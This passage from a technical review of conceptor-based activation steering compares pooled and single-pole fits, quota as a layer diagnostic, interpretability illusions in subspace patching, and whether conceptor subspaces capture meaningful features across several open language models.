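The second control replaces each filter with a hard projection onto its 20 strongest axes, so that only the choice of axes can differ. *Coverage* is the share of the squared length of δ that lies in the subspace. The pooled projection had higher coverage in 251 of 270 comparisons, and its average advantage across all 270 was 10.6 percentage points. Changing λ doesn't affect the axes of the pooled covariance or of R_w, so the 90 comparisons between those two are 30 distinct comparisons, each counted three times. Still, the pooled projection had higher coverage in all 30, which is good evidence that pooling moves useful directions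 into the top 20.

Pooling ranks axes by total variance, so variation within the poles can push an axis that separates them out of the top 20. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) likewise notes that, for single vectors, the direction of highest variance need not lead from negative examples to positive ones. In the geometry paper, the strongest pooled axis alone covered more of the new contrast than the mean difference did in nine of fifteen settings, but less in all five depression settings.

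### The second pole and the centre

Pooling changes the examples and the centre at the same time. A single-pole fit normally subtracts the mean of its own pole, which removes all trace of where that pole lies relative to the other. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues separated the two changes by also fitting single poles around the centre that the pooled fit uses. Every fit received the same number of sentences. The table gives coverage in per cent for 20 axes, with the positive pole before the slash and the negative one after it:

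| Model and data | Pooled | Single pole, own centre | Single pole, shared centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 75.5 | 52.3 / 48.4 | 78.1 / 80.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B, sentiment | 42.7 | 21.8 / 11.4 | 48.3 / 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, depression | 81.6 | 74.2 / 74.4 | 82.6 / 81.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, political stance | 51.7 | 49.8 / 50.8 | 50.1 / 51.0 |

When the fits to a single pole were centred on that pole's own examples, the positive fit did worse than the pooled fit to both poles in all fifteen settings, and the negative fit did worse in fourteen. When they used the shared centre instead, the pooled fit did better than the positive fit in only four settings and better than the negative fit in six. With this centre, fitting either pole alone did better than fitting both together for sentiment in every model.

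If the centre is the midpoint between the poles, the mean of the positive examples is offset from it by δ/2, so their second moment is R₊ + ¼δδᵀ. The pooled covariance, R_w + ¼δδᵀ, has the same separation term. In the worked example, the positive pole fitted around the midpoint has gains of 0.80 and 0.50, compared with 0.75 and 0.67 for the pooled fit, so it passes the direction of δ slightly better.

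An experimenter still needs examples of both poles to find the midpoint, but the second pole's average is enough for that. The spread of its activations around that average adds little to coverage of the contrast. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that ten axes of the pooled fit contained at least 95% of the squared length of the sentiment difference in the Gemma models, while ten axes of either pole alone contained about 10%. They attributed the gap to training on both poles, but the single-pole fits were uncentred, so neither had the midpoint as its reference. The 95% figure was also measured on the same sentences used to fit the conceptor. On review sites left out of the fit, 20 pooled axes contained about 75% in both Gemma models.

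### Changing the comparison

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues then kept the target fixed and changed what they compared it with. For each comparator they fitted two filters on some topics and tested them on the others. One projects onto the source mean difference, which they call the *mean line*. The other is a conceptor limited to its ten strongest axes. The table shows fidelity, which is 100% minus the reconstruction error, for depression:

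| Model | Comparator | Mean line | Ten-axis conceptor | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Flourishing | 23.1 | 66.9 | 43.9 |
| | Ordinary functioning | 34.6 | 68.3 | 33.7 |
| | Explicit absence | 80.3 | 84.0 | 3.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Flourishing | 20.7 | 23.3 | 2.6 |
| | Ordinary functioning | 16.3 | 18.8 | 2.5 |
| | Explicit absence | 29.2 | 32.7 | 3.6 |

In Llama, the nine extra axes seem essential when the depressive sentences are contrasted with flourishing, but almost useless when the same sentences are contrasted with explicit absence. Most of that change comes from the mean line, whose fidelity rises from 23% with flourishing to 80% with explicit absence. This is probably because of the wording. The explicit-absence sentences negate the symptom, so the difference may be much the same for hobbies, sleep and appetite, and one direction is enough to capture it. The flourishing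 sentences use different words for each topic, so their differences vary more.

The comparator's effect varies across the other models and concepts. Gemma and Qwen resemble Llama on depression, but the gain in OLMo hardly depends on the comparator. For sentiment in Llama, the conceptor gains 1.6 points when the comparator is the opposite pole and 10.2 when it is a neutral description, so opposites don't always need more axes. The conceptor did better than the mean line in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, concept and comparator. The exception is OLMo on positive against negative sentiment, where the mean line reached 19.0% and the conceptor 3.7%. The conceptor's ten strongest axes missed most of the contrast, and using 20 axes raised its result to 22.2%.

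Fidelity is low in every model for the contrast between left-leaning and right-leaning sentences. On a new area of policy, the ten-axis conceptor kept 14% of the difference in Gemma-2-2B, 28% in Llama and 4% in OLMo. For the contrast between left-leaning sentences and neutral descriptions of the same policies, the figures were 71%, 77% and 62%. This second contrast probably consists largely of whether a sentence expresses an opinion, which looks similar for health insurance and for taxes. So a conceptor fitted to left and right on some policies may capture little of what separates left from right on a new one.

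### Strengthening both poles

A pooled filter can't favor one pole over the other, because it doesn't encode which is which. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" turns δ into −δ but leaves δδᵀ and every other part of a balanced pooled fit unchanged, so the resulting matrix is identical.

This is useful for someone who wants to strengthen whatever a text expresses. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested it with the amplification rule from the section on steering, h + tC(h − c), where c is the midpoint of the two groups used for fitting. They fitted bipolar and unipolar conceptors on some topics, edited the activations of sentences on other topics, and measured the change with a linear probe trained to tell the positive pole from its opposite. No model generated any text. They matched the average size of the edits, which came to between 1.7% and 7.5% of the typical length of an activation.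 A condition counts as a success if the average score of each pole moves further in its own direction:

| Method | Bipolar: change at positive / opposite pole | Both stronger | Unipolar: change at positive / opposite pole | Both stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the mean difference | +0.294 / −0.294 | 0 of 30 | +0.055 / −0.055 | 0 of 30 |
| Amplifying along the mean line | +0.134 / +0.145 | 30 of 30 | +0.042 / −0.024 | 4 of 30 |
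| Conceptor, one axis | +0.002 / +0.000 | 10 of 30 | +0.018 / −0.015 | 2 of 30 |
| Conceptor, 20 axes | +0.030 / +0.032 | 30 of 30 | +0.018 / −0.008 | 7 of 30 |

Addition had to fail because it moves every sentence the same way. The main finding is the contrast between 30 and 7 for the 20-axis conceptors. The earlier example with coordinates for positivity and emotion shows how this contrast can arise. The bipolar midpoint is (0, 3), and amplifying along (2, 0) with t = 1 moves the average positive sentence from (1, 3) to (2, 3) and the average negative sentence from (−1, 3) to (−2, 3). The unipolar midpoint is (0.5, 1.5), and amplifying along (1, 3) moves the average negative sentence to (−0.7, 3.9), making it more emotional but less negative.

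The test suits the bipolar fit because the probe measures the contrast between positive and opposite examples, which was used to fit the bipolar conceptor but not the unipolar one. The 30 bipolar conditions are also 15 combinations of model and concept, each counted twice, once for each way of setting the size of the edit. That size can't change the sign of an effect measured by a linear probe. Success required only that both changes exceed 10⁻¹⁰, although the smallest average change for the 20-axis bipolar conceptor was 0.0045.

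The effect doesn't require more axes, since amplifying along the bipolar mean line also succeeded in all 30 conditions and moved the scores more than four times as far. But each condition, a combination of model and concept, averages four tests on different topics, and the conceptor was more dependable in the individual tests. Out of 60 such tests, it strengthened both poles in 56, while the mean line did so in 38. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that which method did better was related to how much of the variance along the mean line came from the separation of the poles. In the 25 fits where that share was at least half, the mean line always had the better result at its weaker pole. In the other 35, where variation within the poles dominated, the conceptor did better in 26. They call this comparison exploratory, but the rule is worth testing on new data because an experimenter can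 calculate the share before steering.

Including both poles in a unipolar fit doesn't fix it; the fit has to contrast the poles with each other. When positive and negative sentences were grouped together and compared with neutral ones, amplifying along the resulting mean line did not strengthen both poles in any of the 30 conditions. In 119 of 120 fits, both poles lay on the same side of the centre, so the edit pushed their scores the same way.

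### When the model already leans to one side

In generated text, a filter without a preferred pole can still have a lopsided effect. The main comparisons in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* left out the usual difference between poles, but an appendix tests it on sentiment in Gemma-2-2B-IT. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured win ratios separately for prompts of each pole:

| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
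|---|---|---|
| Adding positive minus negative | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Adding negative minus positive | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Pooled conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The paper describes the conceptor as balanced. It is much more balanced than either vector, and it had the best result on positive prompts. But its score of 0.48 on negative prompts means that it beat the unsteered model on fewer than half of them, so there is no sign here that it strengthened negative sentiment.

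The political multiple-choice test from the section on steering shows the same asymmetry more clearly. The pooled conceptor raised the average probability of the left-leaning answer from 0.64 to 0.80. Among the political answers the model chose, the left-leaning share rose from 76% to 84%, so the filter did more than turn neutral answers into political ones at the existing ratio. When the prompt told the model it was a Republican, that share was 53% without the filter and 54% with it.

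We would expect this if the filter enlarges a lean the model already has and leaves an even split roughly even. The sizes of the effects are uncertain because there were only two tests, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues chose the best setting for each method. But someone who applies a "political" conceptor to make a model less evasive may also make its answers more one-sided, even if they balanced the training sentences carefully.

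### Quota as a guide to layers

The examples also determine how large a conceptor is. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues proposed in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* that the quota, the average gain, could show at which layer a model represents a concept most clearly. They fitted a pooled conceptor at every layer with α = 10 and compared the quotas with the AUCs of linear probes trained on public datasets. As an alternative they used the *explained-variance ratio*, the share of the eigenvalue total that belongs to the ten strongest axes. These are some of the correlations across layers:

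| Model | Probe dataset | Explained variance | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| | Hyperpartisan News | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| | Hyperpartisan News | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| | Reddit Depression | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| | Clinical Depression | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Quota had a higher correlation than the explained-variance ratio in 13 of 18 cases. The gap is widest in Qwen, where a few axes hold nearly all the variance at every layer, so the explained-variance ratio hardly changes. In Gemma-2-2B, the explained-variance ratio had the higher correlation on four of the six datasets.

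A correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, but not whether the rise is large enough to matter. The highest correlation, 0.96, comes from Reddit Depression, where the probes scored between about 0.96 and 0.99 at every layer, so even the worst choice of layer would lose at most about three points. On Clinical Depression, where the probes did poorly at every layer, quota was of little help in two of the three models.

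The geometry paper repeats the analysis with five models and reaches a much more cautious conclusion. The correlation for quota was positive in all 30 combinations of model and dataset and higher than that for explained variance in 20. It averaged 0.79, compared with 0.50 for explained variance. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues then tested how much of the correlation remains after accounting for depth, because two quantities that both tend to rise through a network will correlate even if they are unrelated. After they removed a smooth trend over depth from both curves, the average correlation for quota fell to 0.205. Adjusting for the scale of the activations as well left it at 0.216, so depth seems to account for most of the original figure. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama the adjusted correlation stayed near 0.5, which suggests that quota adds something beyond depth in some models.

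Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also tried choosing the layer with the highest quota. On average, probes there scored 1.7 points of AUC below probes at the middle layer, which takes no calculation to find. The other measures did worse, with explained variance 2.5 points below. They conclude that these comparisons don't establish maximum quota as a reliable rule for choosing probe layers. This conclusion withdraws much of the earlier paper's claim to a "parameter-free layer-selection diagnostic". The method was also never quite free of parameters or labels, since someone has to set the aperture and supply 100 contrastive pairs.

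### Size and the number of sentences

The 200 training sentences in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* limit the total gain, tr(C), to 200. At α = 10, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report these averages over layers:

| Concept | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 196.4 | 197.7 | 188.7 |
| Politics | 197.3 | 197.9 | 191.5 |
| Depression | 197.8 | 198.3 | 193.8 |

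On the Gemma models, the conceptors pass nearly everything in the span of their examples. The gains total 196.4 over 200 axes, an average of 0.98, so the filter is close to a hard projection, and the number of sentences almost entirely determines its size. Another 200 varied sentences would normally add another 200 directions in 2,304 dimensions, which would probably bring the total close to 400.

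Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues note that the order of the three concepts is the same in every model, and interpret this as a sign that depression is more complex than sentiment. But the differences on Gemma are between 0.2 and 1.4 out of 200, and may instead reflect how similar the training sentences are to one another. Each axis falls short of a full gain by λ/(r + λ). With λ = 0.01, the shortfall is 0.001 for an axis with r = 10, 0.01 for one with r = 1 and 0.09 for one with r = 0.1, so the weakest axes determine how far the total lies below 200. Weak axes arise when sentences nearly repeat one another, so a set of short, similar statements such as "I feel great today" would have a lower total than a set that covers nine different symptoms, regardless of how the model represents the concepts.

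The same arithmetic limits how useful quota is for describing layers. Near saturation, quota changes with the weakest directions in the sample, which are also the most likely to reflect accidents of wording. A smaller aperture, or one tied to the average eigenvalue, would make quota sensitive to the stronger directions again.

Other measures of dimension have a similar problem. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) derives an approximate formula for the error in one of them. If all stimuli and neurons respond about equally strongly, it becomes

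1/measured = 1/true + 1/P + 1/Q,

where P is the number of stimuli and Q the number of neurons. With very many neurons, a representation of 500 dimensions would appear to have about 143 when measured with 200 stimuli and about 333 with 1,000. The formula doesn't apply to quota, but it shows why a count of dimensions needs to come with a sample size, and ideally with a curve of how the count grows as sentences are added.

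### Layers for reading and layers for steering

Even if quota predicted probe scores well, it could still point to the wrong layer for steering, because a probe only requires the information to be present, while an intervention requires later layers to act on it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) examined emotion in three models that handle several kinds of input. The best layer for a probe ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through the network, while the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74%.

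In speech models, probe accuracy does not always predict which layers are best to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) tested this for the speaker's sex or gender in Whisper, a speech recogniser, and reports a rank correlation of 0.004 across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, while steering helped most at layer 23. For age in another model, HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers for probing and steering were next to each other.

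For conceptors, the evidence is mostly visual. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues observe that in Gemma-2-2B the quota for sentiment peaks in layers 3 to 10, where conceptors outperformed addition by the most. They observe that the advantage for politics appears later, in layers 15 to 24. They give no statistic for how closely the quota tracks this advantage, and the geometry paper states that finding good steering layers requires direct intervention studies.

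*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by a score called d′ (in statistics, usually the gap between two means in standard deviations), then steers at the top-ranked layer by adding a mean difference. Across three models and several behaviours, steering at that layer gave a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement, with five steered runs instead of 110. Trying the top three layers raised the figure to 97%. The same test would be easy to run for quota, with the middle layer as the baseline.

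## Whether the subspaces correspond to meaningful features

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe conceptors as preserving a concept's "full multidimensional subspace". The formula guarantees much less, namely that the filter favours directions in which a set of activations is large. To get from there to a feature that the model uses, five claims have to hold:

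1. The examples vary in the concept and in little else.
2. The directions with the most variance belong to the concept.
3. The network uses those directions when it processes text.
4. Filtering changes the output by acting on those directions.
5. The same directions serve on text that is unlike the examples.

If any of them fails, the filter may still be useful, but its success no longer tells us what its axes mean.

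### Examples that vary in more than the concept

The clearest examples of subspaces that match meaningful features come from averaged activations. *A conceptor by any other name* uses persona vectors, each of which averages the activations from roughly a thousand lines spoken in one role, such as a pirate. The topics vary from line to line, so their effects largely cancel out, and the differences between the vectors should mostly reflect persona. A role's constant habits, such as a pirate's talk of ships, remain in the average.

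Single sentences have no such protection, so the geometry paper includes a control for topic. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues took 24 topics per concept and left one out at a time. From each remaining topic they took one sentence that expressed the concept, mixing the two poles. The 20 strongest axes of the centred activations defined one subspace, and neutral sentences on the same topics gave a second in the same way. The researchers then measured how much of the difference between the poles on the omitted topic lay in each subspace. The table shows this coverage in per cent. Each concept had two sets of neutral sentences, and the table uses the one with the higher coverage.

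| Model | Sentiment sentences | Neutral | Political sentences | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7 | 11.5 | 18.4 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.5 | 10.2 | 19.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 37.9 | 22.7 | 24.9 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 15.9 | 20.2 | 9.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 11.9 | 6.0 | 11.1 | 3.9 |

The concept sentences had higher coverage than the control sentences in all 40 combinations of model, concept, layer and method of reading the activations. The subspaces therefore contain more than the topics of their examples, at least for sentiment and political leaning; the control doesn't cover depression. Wording may still explain some of the difference, because "wonderfully engaging" and "painfully dull" share a grammatical pattern that "I watched the film in the evening" lacks. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the control does not completely separate concept, topic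 and wording.

A random 20-dimensional subspace would cover between 0.5% and 1% of the difference, and every set of neutral sentences covers at least six times as much. Activations seem to vary along some directions in almost any collection of sentences, so a random subspace is too weak a control.

Each of these fits uses only about 23 sentences, and 23 centred activations span at most 22 dimensions. Keeping 20 of those dimensions discards almost nothing, so the control tests whether the concept lies somewhere in the span of the examples, not whether it lies along the strongest axes. A harder control would replace the neutral sentences with ones that vary strongly in something else, for example half in the past tense and half in the future.

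The conceptors may contain a confident human voice as well as the intended concept, because the training sentences include short first-person assertions such as "I feel great today" and "I support student debt relief". The published samples of steered text suggest this. When asked what it loved most about its family, the unsteered model replied that a language model doesn't have one. With the sentiment conceptor, it wrote that its family was always there for it and mentioned annual camping trips. Given the prompt "I think the trial was rigged", the unsteered model replied with a request for reasons, while the model with the political conceptor wrote that the prosecution's evidence was weak and the judge biased. A few selected samples aren't enough to confirm the explanation, but it would be easy to test a conceptor fitted to neutral first-person statements on the same prompts.

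Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues first presented the extra directions as an advantage, writing that a conceptor retains "stylistic, contextual, and co-occurring semantic dimensions" that a single vector loses. The geometry paper is more cautious, warning that these directions may reflect topic or wording. They cause side effects for someone who wants to change only the sentiment of a text.

Ye and colleagues use *tail subtraction* to remove the parts of the activations that reflect the chat formatting, the user's question and generic preparation for continuing the text before they compute a steering vector. They run the model on a prompt that sets up the target behaviour and again on the last part of that prompt alone, then subtract the second activation from the first. This steered better than an ordinary contrast between positive and negative prompts. One could also fit a conceptor to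 these differences.

### Strong directions and relevant ones

For a fixed λ, a conceptor's gain along an axis, r/(r + λ), depends only on the variance r of the activations along that axis. Suppose the example sentences cover many topics and differ in sentiment, and their activations have a variance of 100 along a topic direction but only 0.1 along a sentiment direction. At λ = 1, the gains are 0.99 and 0.09, so the conceptor keeps nearly all of the topic component and removes 91% of the sentiment component. The typical topic component is 32 times as large as the sentiment component before filtering and 344 times as large afterwards.

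Changing the aperture can't fix this, because the direction with more variance has the higher gain at every λ. At λ = 0.001 the gains are 1.00 and 0.99, so the filter preserves the sentiment but no longer selects between the two directions.

A plain mean difference is also unreliable here. With 100 unrelated sentences per pole, chance would typically separate the two averages by about 1.4 along the topic direction, more than twice the true separation of 0.63 along the sentiment direction. Writing positive and negative sentences about the same topics removes most of this error. Using the direction A⁻¹δ, from the mean-separation term of the pooled conceptor, also removes most of it, because each component of δ is divided by the within-pole variance plus λ. If sentiment doesn't vary within a pole, this division changes (1.4, 0.63) to (0.014, 0.63).

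The Boolean operations can partly repair the conceptor. A conceptor fitted to neutral sentences about the same topics also has a gain of 0.99 along the topic direction, but a gain of zero along the sentiment direction. "Concept AND NOT neutral" has gains of 0.01 for topic and 0.09 for sentiment, and multiplying the output by a constant can restore its size. The robot filter of Miao and colleagues has the same structure, with failed attempts in place of the neutral sentences. A footnote in *A conceptor by any other name* points to another repair. The usual gains are optimal only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Where it isn't, a "whitened" version would replace λI with a multiple of the noise covariance.

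It is unclear how often real concepts are as quiet as this example, but two results in the geometry paper bear on the question. In the first, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the poles apart and tested them on groups of texts left out of the fit. One classifier used only the single coordinate from the mean-separation term, while another used the coordinates on the 20 strongest pooled axes. The single-coordinate classifier was more accurate in 25 of 30 conditions and tied in two. In the other three, all on sentiment, it was less accurate by under one percentage point. At the middle layer, its largest lead was on political stance in Llama, with 64.8% accuracy against 59.4%.

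The mean-separation term gives more weight to low-activity axes than the pooled ranking does, so we would expect this result if some of the information about the label lay outside the top 20 axes. But using 20 coordinates also makes it easier for a classifier to learn coincidental patterns in the training topics. Training the classifier on the next 20 axes would help distinguish the two explanations.

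The other result comes from estimating the difference between poles from small samples of sentences. If the accidental differences between sentences lay entirely outside the 20 strongest axes, hard projection onto those axes would cut the loss from 1 to about 0.5. For sentiment, the loss fell only to 0.950 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.988 in Llama and 0.996 in Qwen. In these models, the strongest axes evidently hold most of what makes one review differ from another, along with whatever sentiment they hold. In OLMo the loss fell to 0.604, which means that much more of the accidental variation lies outside those axes.

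### What a successful intervention can establish

Experimenters can't tell from the variance along a direction whether later layers use it, so they intervene and observe the output. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) states that it is unclear exactly why steering activations works. This is hard to explain partly because many different interventions can succeed equally well.

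If the output depends only on the first coordinate of an activation, adding (1, 2) has exactly the same effect as adding (1, −2), although the cosine between these vectors is −0.6. We can't distinguish the two vectors by steering with them, and neither is a good description of what the output depends on.

Real steering vectors behave somewhat like this. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly well. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues cite a 2026 study of human values by Abootorabi and colleagues, in which methods with comparable steering performance differed substantially in how well their geometry reflected the relationships among the values. If different geometries can steer equally well, good steering with a conceptor is weak evidence that its geometry reflects meaningful features.

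#### The illusion in subspace patching

An intervention can even succeed along a direction that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how this happens in *subspace patching*, which replaces the part of one activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the same part of another activation. This requires both a *disconnected* direction, which varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and a *dormant* direction, which hardly varies in ordinary text but would affect the output if the activation changed along it.

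Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the first is disconnected, meaning that it varies with sentiment but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, so it stays at 0 in ordinary text, but the output equals its value. Positive text has the activation (1, 0) and negative text (−1, 0), so the output is 0 for both. If an experimenter patches the positive text's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) into the negative text, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the output rises to 1. The experimenter could easily conclude that the diagonal carries sentiment to the output, although sentiment doesn't affect the output in ordinary text.

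Makelov and colleagues point out that larger subspaces can mislead in the same way, because adding directions that stay nearly constant for the concept in question doesn't remove the diagonal's misleading effect. They think such directions are likely to exist in high-dimensional activations.

They criticize methods such as *distributed alignment search*. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that the experimenter proposes an algorithm the network might implement, then uses gradient descent to look for subspaces that match the algorithm's variables. A subspace matches well if patching it changes the output as the algorithm predicts, so the search can settle on a direction like the diagonal.

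*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the technical definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributes the illusions that Makelov and colleagues observed in practice to how Makelov's group trained and evaluated the method. The objection to the definition seems fair, because almost any real feature direction will have some component that later layers ignore. A more useful test is whether the component that later layers do read varies with the concept in ordinary text.

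#### How exposed conceptors are

A conceptor avoids the simplest form of the illusion because it is fitted to natural variation rather than to an effect on the output. In the example, its gain is positive along the first coordinate and zero along the second, so patching with it leaves the dormant direction at 0 and the output unchanged. The transplant rule, h + C(d − h), is this kind of patching with soft gains.

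This protection depends on handling the centre c correctly. Suppose the dormant coordinate equals 2 in all text and the output changes if it drops below 1.5. A conceptor fitted to centred activations has no gain along that coordinate, but the rule h′ = c + C(h − c) restores the 2. If an experimenter leaves out c and interpolates with β = 0.5, the coordinate falls to 1 and the output changes, even though the coordinate carried no information.

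The pseudocode for Miao and colleagues' robot filter subtracts each group's mean before fitting, but then multiplies the raw activation by the filter. Some of the improvement in success rates could therefore come from shifting coordinates that never distinguished successes from failures. However, subtracting the means also removes the difference between them from the fit, so the success and failure groups influence the filter only through the spread of their activations. If a control ruled out the shift as the cause, the robot result would be some of the best evidence that the shape of the activation cloud matters.

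Jaeger still provides the strongest demonstration that a subspace controls behaviour, but he trained the network's connections on the same activations he fitted the conceptors to. Pretrained language models are not trained this way, so their later layers may not use the directions in which activations vary across a sample of 200 sentences.

### One direction or several

Much of the evidence for features that affect a model's behaviour concerns single directions. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues cite Marks and Tegmark, who found mean-difference directions for truth that can generalise across datasets and influence a model's outputs. They also cite Sofroniew and colleagues, who in 2026 identified vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed the model's behaviour by steering along them. Intervening on a single direction also affects whether models refuse harmful requests.

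*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* outlines a theoretical reason why one direction could be enough. If a model has learned the log-odds of a concept against its absence, all directions that make the concept more probable are parallel. In the simplest case, the log-odds equal wᵀh + b, where h is the activation, and moving h at right angles to w does not change them.

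That argument applies to yes-or-no concepts. A concept with k alternatives has k − 1 independent log-odds and may need that many dimensions. A cyclic quantity, such as the day of the week, needs a plane if each day is equally far from the next. Jaeger's sine waves also need more than a line. A state confined to a line would pass through the same point as the wave rose and as it fell. Because the network's next state depends only on its current one, the state would have to move the same way both times, so it could not produce the wave.

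The model may need several directions to represent political leaning, because views on taxes and on abortion are partly separate. This would fit the finding that the left–right difference transfers poorly to new areas of policy. "Political leaning" might then be a label that people apply to several features in the model.

#### What extra axes preserve

In the geometry paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue for several directions mainly from reconstruction. They compared the 20 pooled axes with a single direction that they chose from twelve candidates, including the mean difference and the weights of trained classifiers. The 20 axes covered more of the difference between poles in all 440 tests on unseen groups, which is unsurprising with 20 times as many directions. More interestingly, the selected direction covered less than the plain mean difference in 28 of 60 conditions, so choosing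 a direction by its performance on the training groups often didn't help it transfer.

They also measured how much of an unseen sentence's activation the filter retains. Going from one axis to 20 raised the retained share by 7.2 percentage points for sentiment, 13.2 for depression and 15.1 for political stance. They attribute the larger increases to depression and politics being more complicated concepts. But the stance collection consists of tweets on subjects from atheism to climate change, and the depression collection covers fourteen kinds of symptom, so the extra axes could also be retaining subject matter. Repeating the measurement on neutral sentences with an equal range of subjects would show how much of the increase is due to the concept.

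*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* reports that conceptors and additive steering perform about equally well at layers where one axis accounts for most of the variance. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues take this to mean that the concept is nearly one-dimensional at those layers. But the conceptors were computed without subtracting the average activation, so the dominant axis might equally be the direction of that average, which has little to do with how many dimensions the concept has.

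#### What one axis does to generated text

When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested filters on generated text in the geometry paper, a conceptor reduced to its strongest axis did as well as the full conceptor. This agrees with the evidence for single directions, but it is hard to reconcile with another of their results. When they edited activations and scored them with a probe, amplifying along the strongest axis of a bipolar conceptor moved the scores by only about 0.001 on average, while amplifying along 20 axes moved them by about 0.03.

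Oddly, an axis that has so little effect on the probe is enough to strengthen the text. The discrepancy may arise because the two tests use activations from different positions. Alternatively, the choice of axis may hardly matter, and the filter may work by pulling activations towards their centre.

Two controls would help decide between these explanations, but the generation test includes neither. One keeps the conceptor's gains but applies them to different axes. Random axes are the simplest choice, but 20 of them contain less than 1% of the squared length of a typical deviation from the centre, so the filter would remove nearly all of that deviation and might well make the text incoherent. Axes fitted to neutral sentences would give a fairer comparison if the filter's strength were adjusted so that it removed the same share of the activation as the conceptor. If this neutral filter strengthened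 sentiment just as much, the conceptor's effect would not depend on its axes representing the concept.

The other control removes every direction except the mean difference. With u = δ/‖δ‖ and a single gain g, the filter is

h′ = (1 − β)h + β[c + g uuᵀ(h − c)].

If the mean-only filter matched the full conceptor, the spread of the activations within each pole would have contributed nothing to the steering. The "mean-line amplification" in the generation test doesn't test this, because it uses the same direction as the filter but leaves everything perpendicular to it intact.

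### Steering unfamiliar text

A subspace that represents a concept should also work on text that differs from the examples used to compute it. Steering vectors often don't. Earlier work had found that a vector with a positive average effect can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. Braun investigated why, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

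Braun found that steering is less reliable when the individual differences between paired examples point in different directions, or when the positive and negative activations overlap along the steering direction. He concludes that steering vectors fail when a single linear direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Conceptors only partly avoid the first problem. Suppose half the pairs differ by (2, 3) and the other half by (2, −3). Their mean difference is (2, 0), so the second coordinate cancels. A conceptor fitted to both poles around their common midpoint keeps that coordinate and, at λ = 1, gives it a larger gain (0.69) than the first (0.50). But the conceptor, like any pooled filter, can only strengthen the sign an input already has.

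Overlap between the poles is harder to remove. If their averages lie 1 apart along an axis where each pole has a spread of 2, a gain of 0.5 reduces the distance to 0.5 and the spread to 1, so the poles overlap as much as before. Using several axes could still help if together they separate the poles better than the mean difference alone does.

The geometry paper has some evidence for this. In the 35 fits where variation within the poles dominated the mean difference, amplifying along 20 conceptor axes strengthened both poles in 31 cases, while amplifying along the mean difference did so in 13. Braun's work predicts that a single vector will be unreliable under these conditions. However, the paper measured the strengthening with probe scores rather than in generated text. If the relevant representation is non-linear, as Braun suspects, a conceptor won't capture it either, because conceptors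 are linear maps.

Conceptors are far from reliable on individual prompts when steering generated text. The best win ratio on 500 separate prompts was 0.72, for sentiment in Gemma-2-9B-IT, which means the steered answer scored no higher than the original on more than a quarter of them. It would be useful to know whether conceptors and steering vectors fail on the same inputs, because shared failures would suggest that the problem lies in the example sentences or the model rather than the shape of the filter.

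The position in the text from which an activation is taken can matter as much as the text's subject. Ye and colleagues gave models relations to complete and computed vectors from activations just before or just after the answer appeared. The vectors from before the answer steered reliably, while those from after it were much weaker, even though the answer was by then in the text. A subspace fitted to finished sentences may therefore be useful for detecting a concept in what the model has read but poor at making the model produce it.

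Transfer can also be tested against human judgement. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, who constructed directions for symptoms of depression and found that the scores of new texts along these directions agreed with clinicians' annotations. This ties the directions to a distinction that experts draw independently of the training sentences, though it doesn't show that the model uses the directions. A similar test of conceptors could use the filtered length of an activation as the score.

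### Sparse autoencoders and downstream effects

Conceptors begin with a concept that somebody has named and illustrated. A *sparse autoencoder* begins with activations from ordinary text and no labels. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary,

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where nearly all the coefficients aᵢ are zero for any given activation. Researchers then read the texts on which a direction is active and try to name it.

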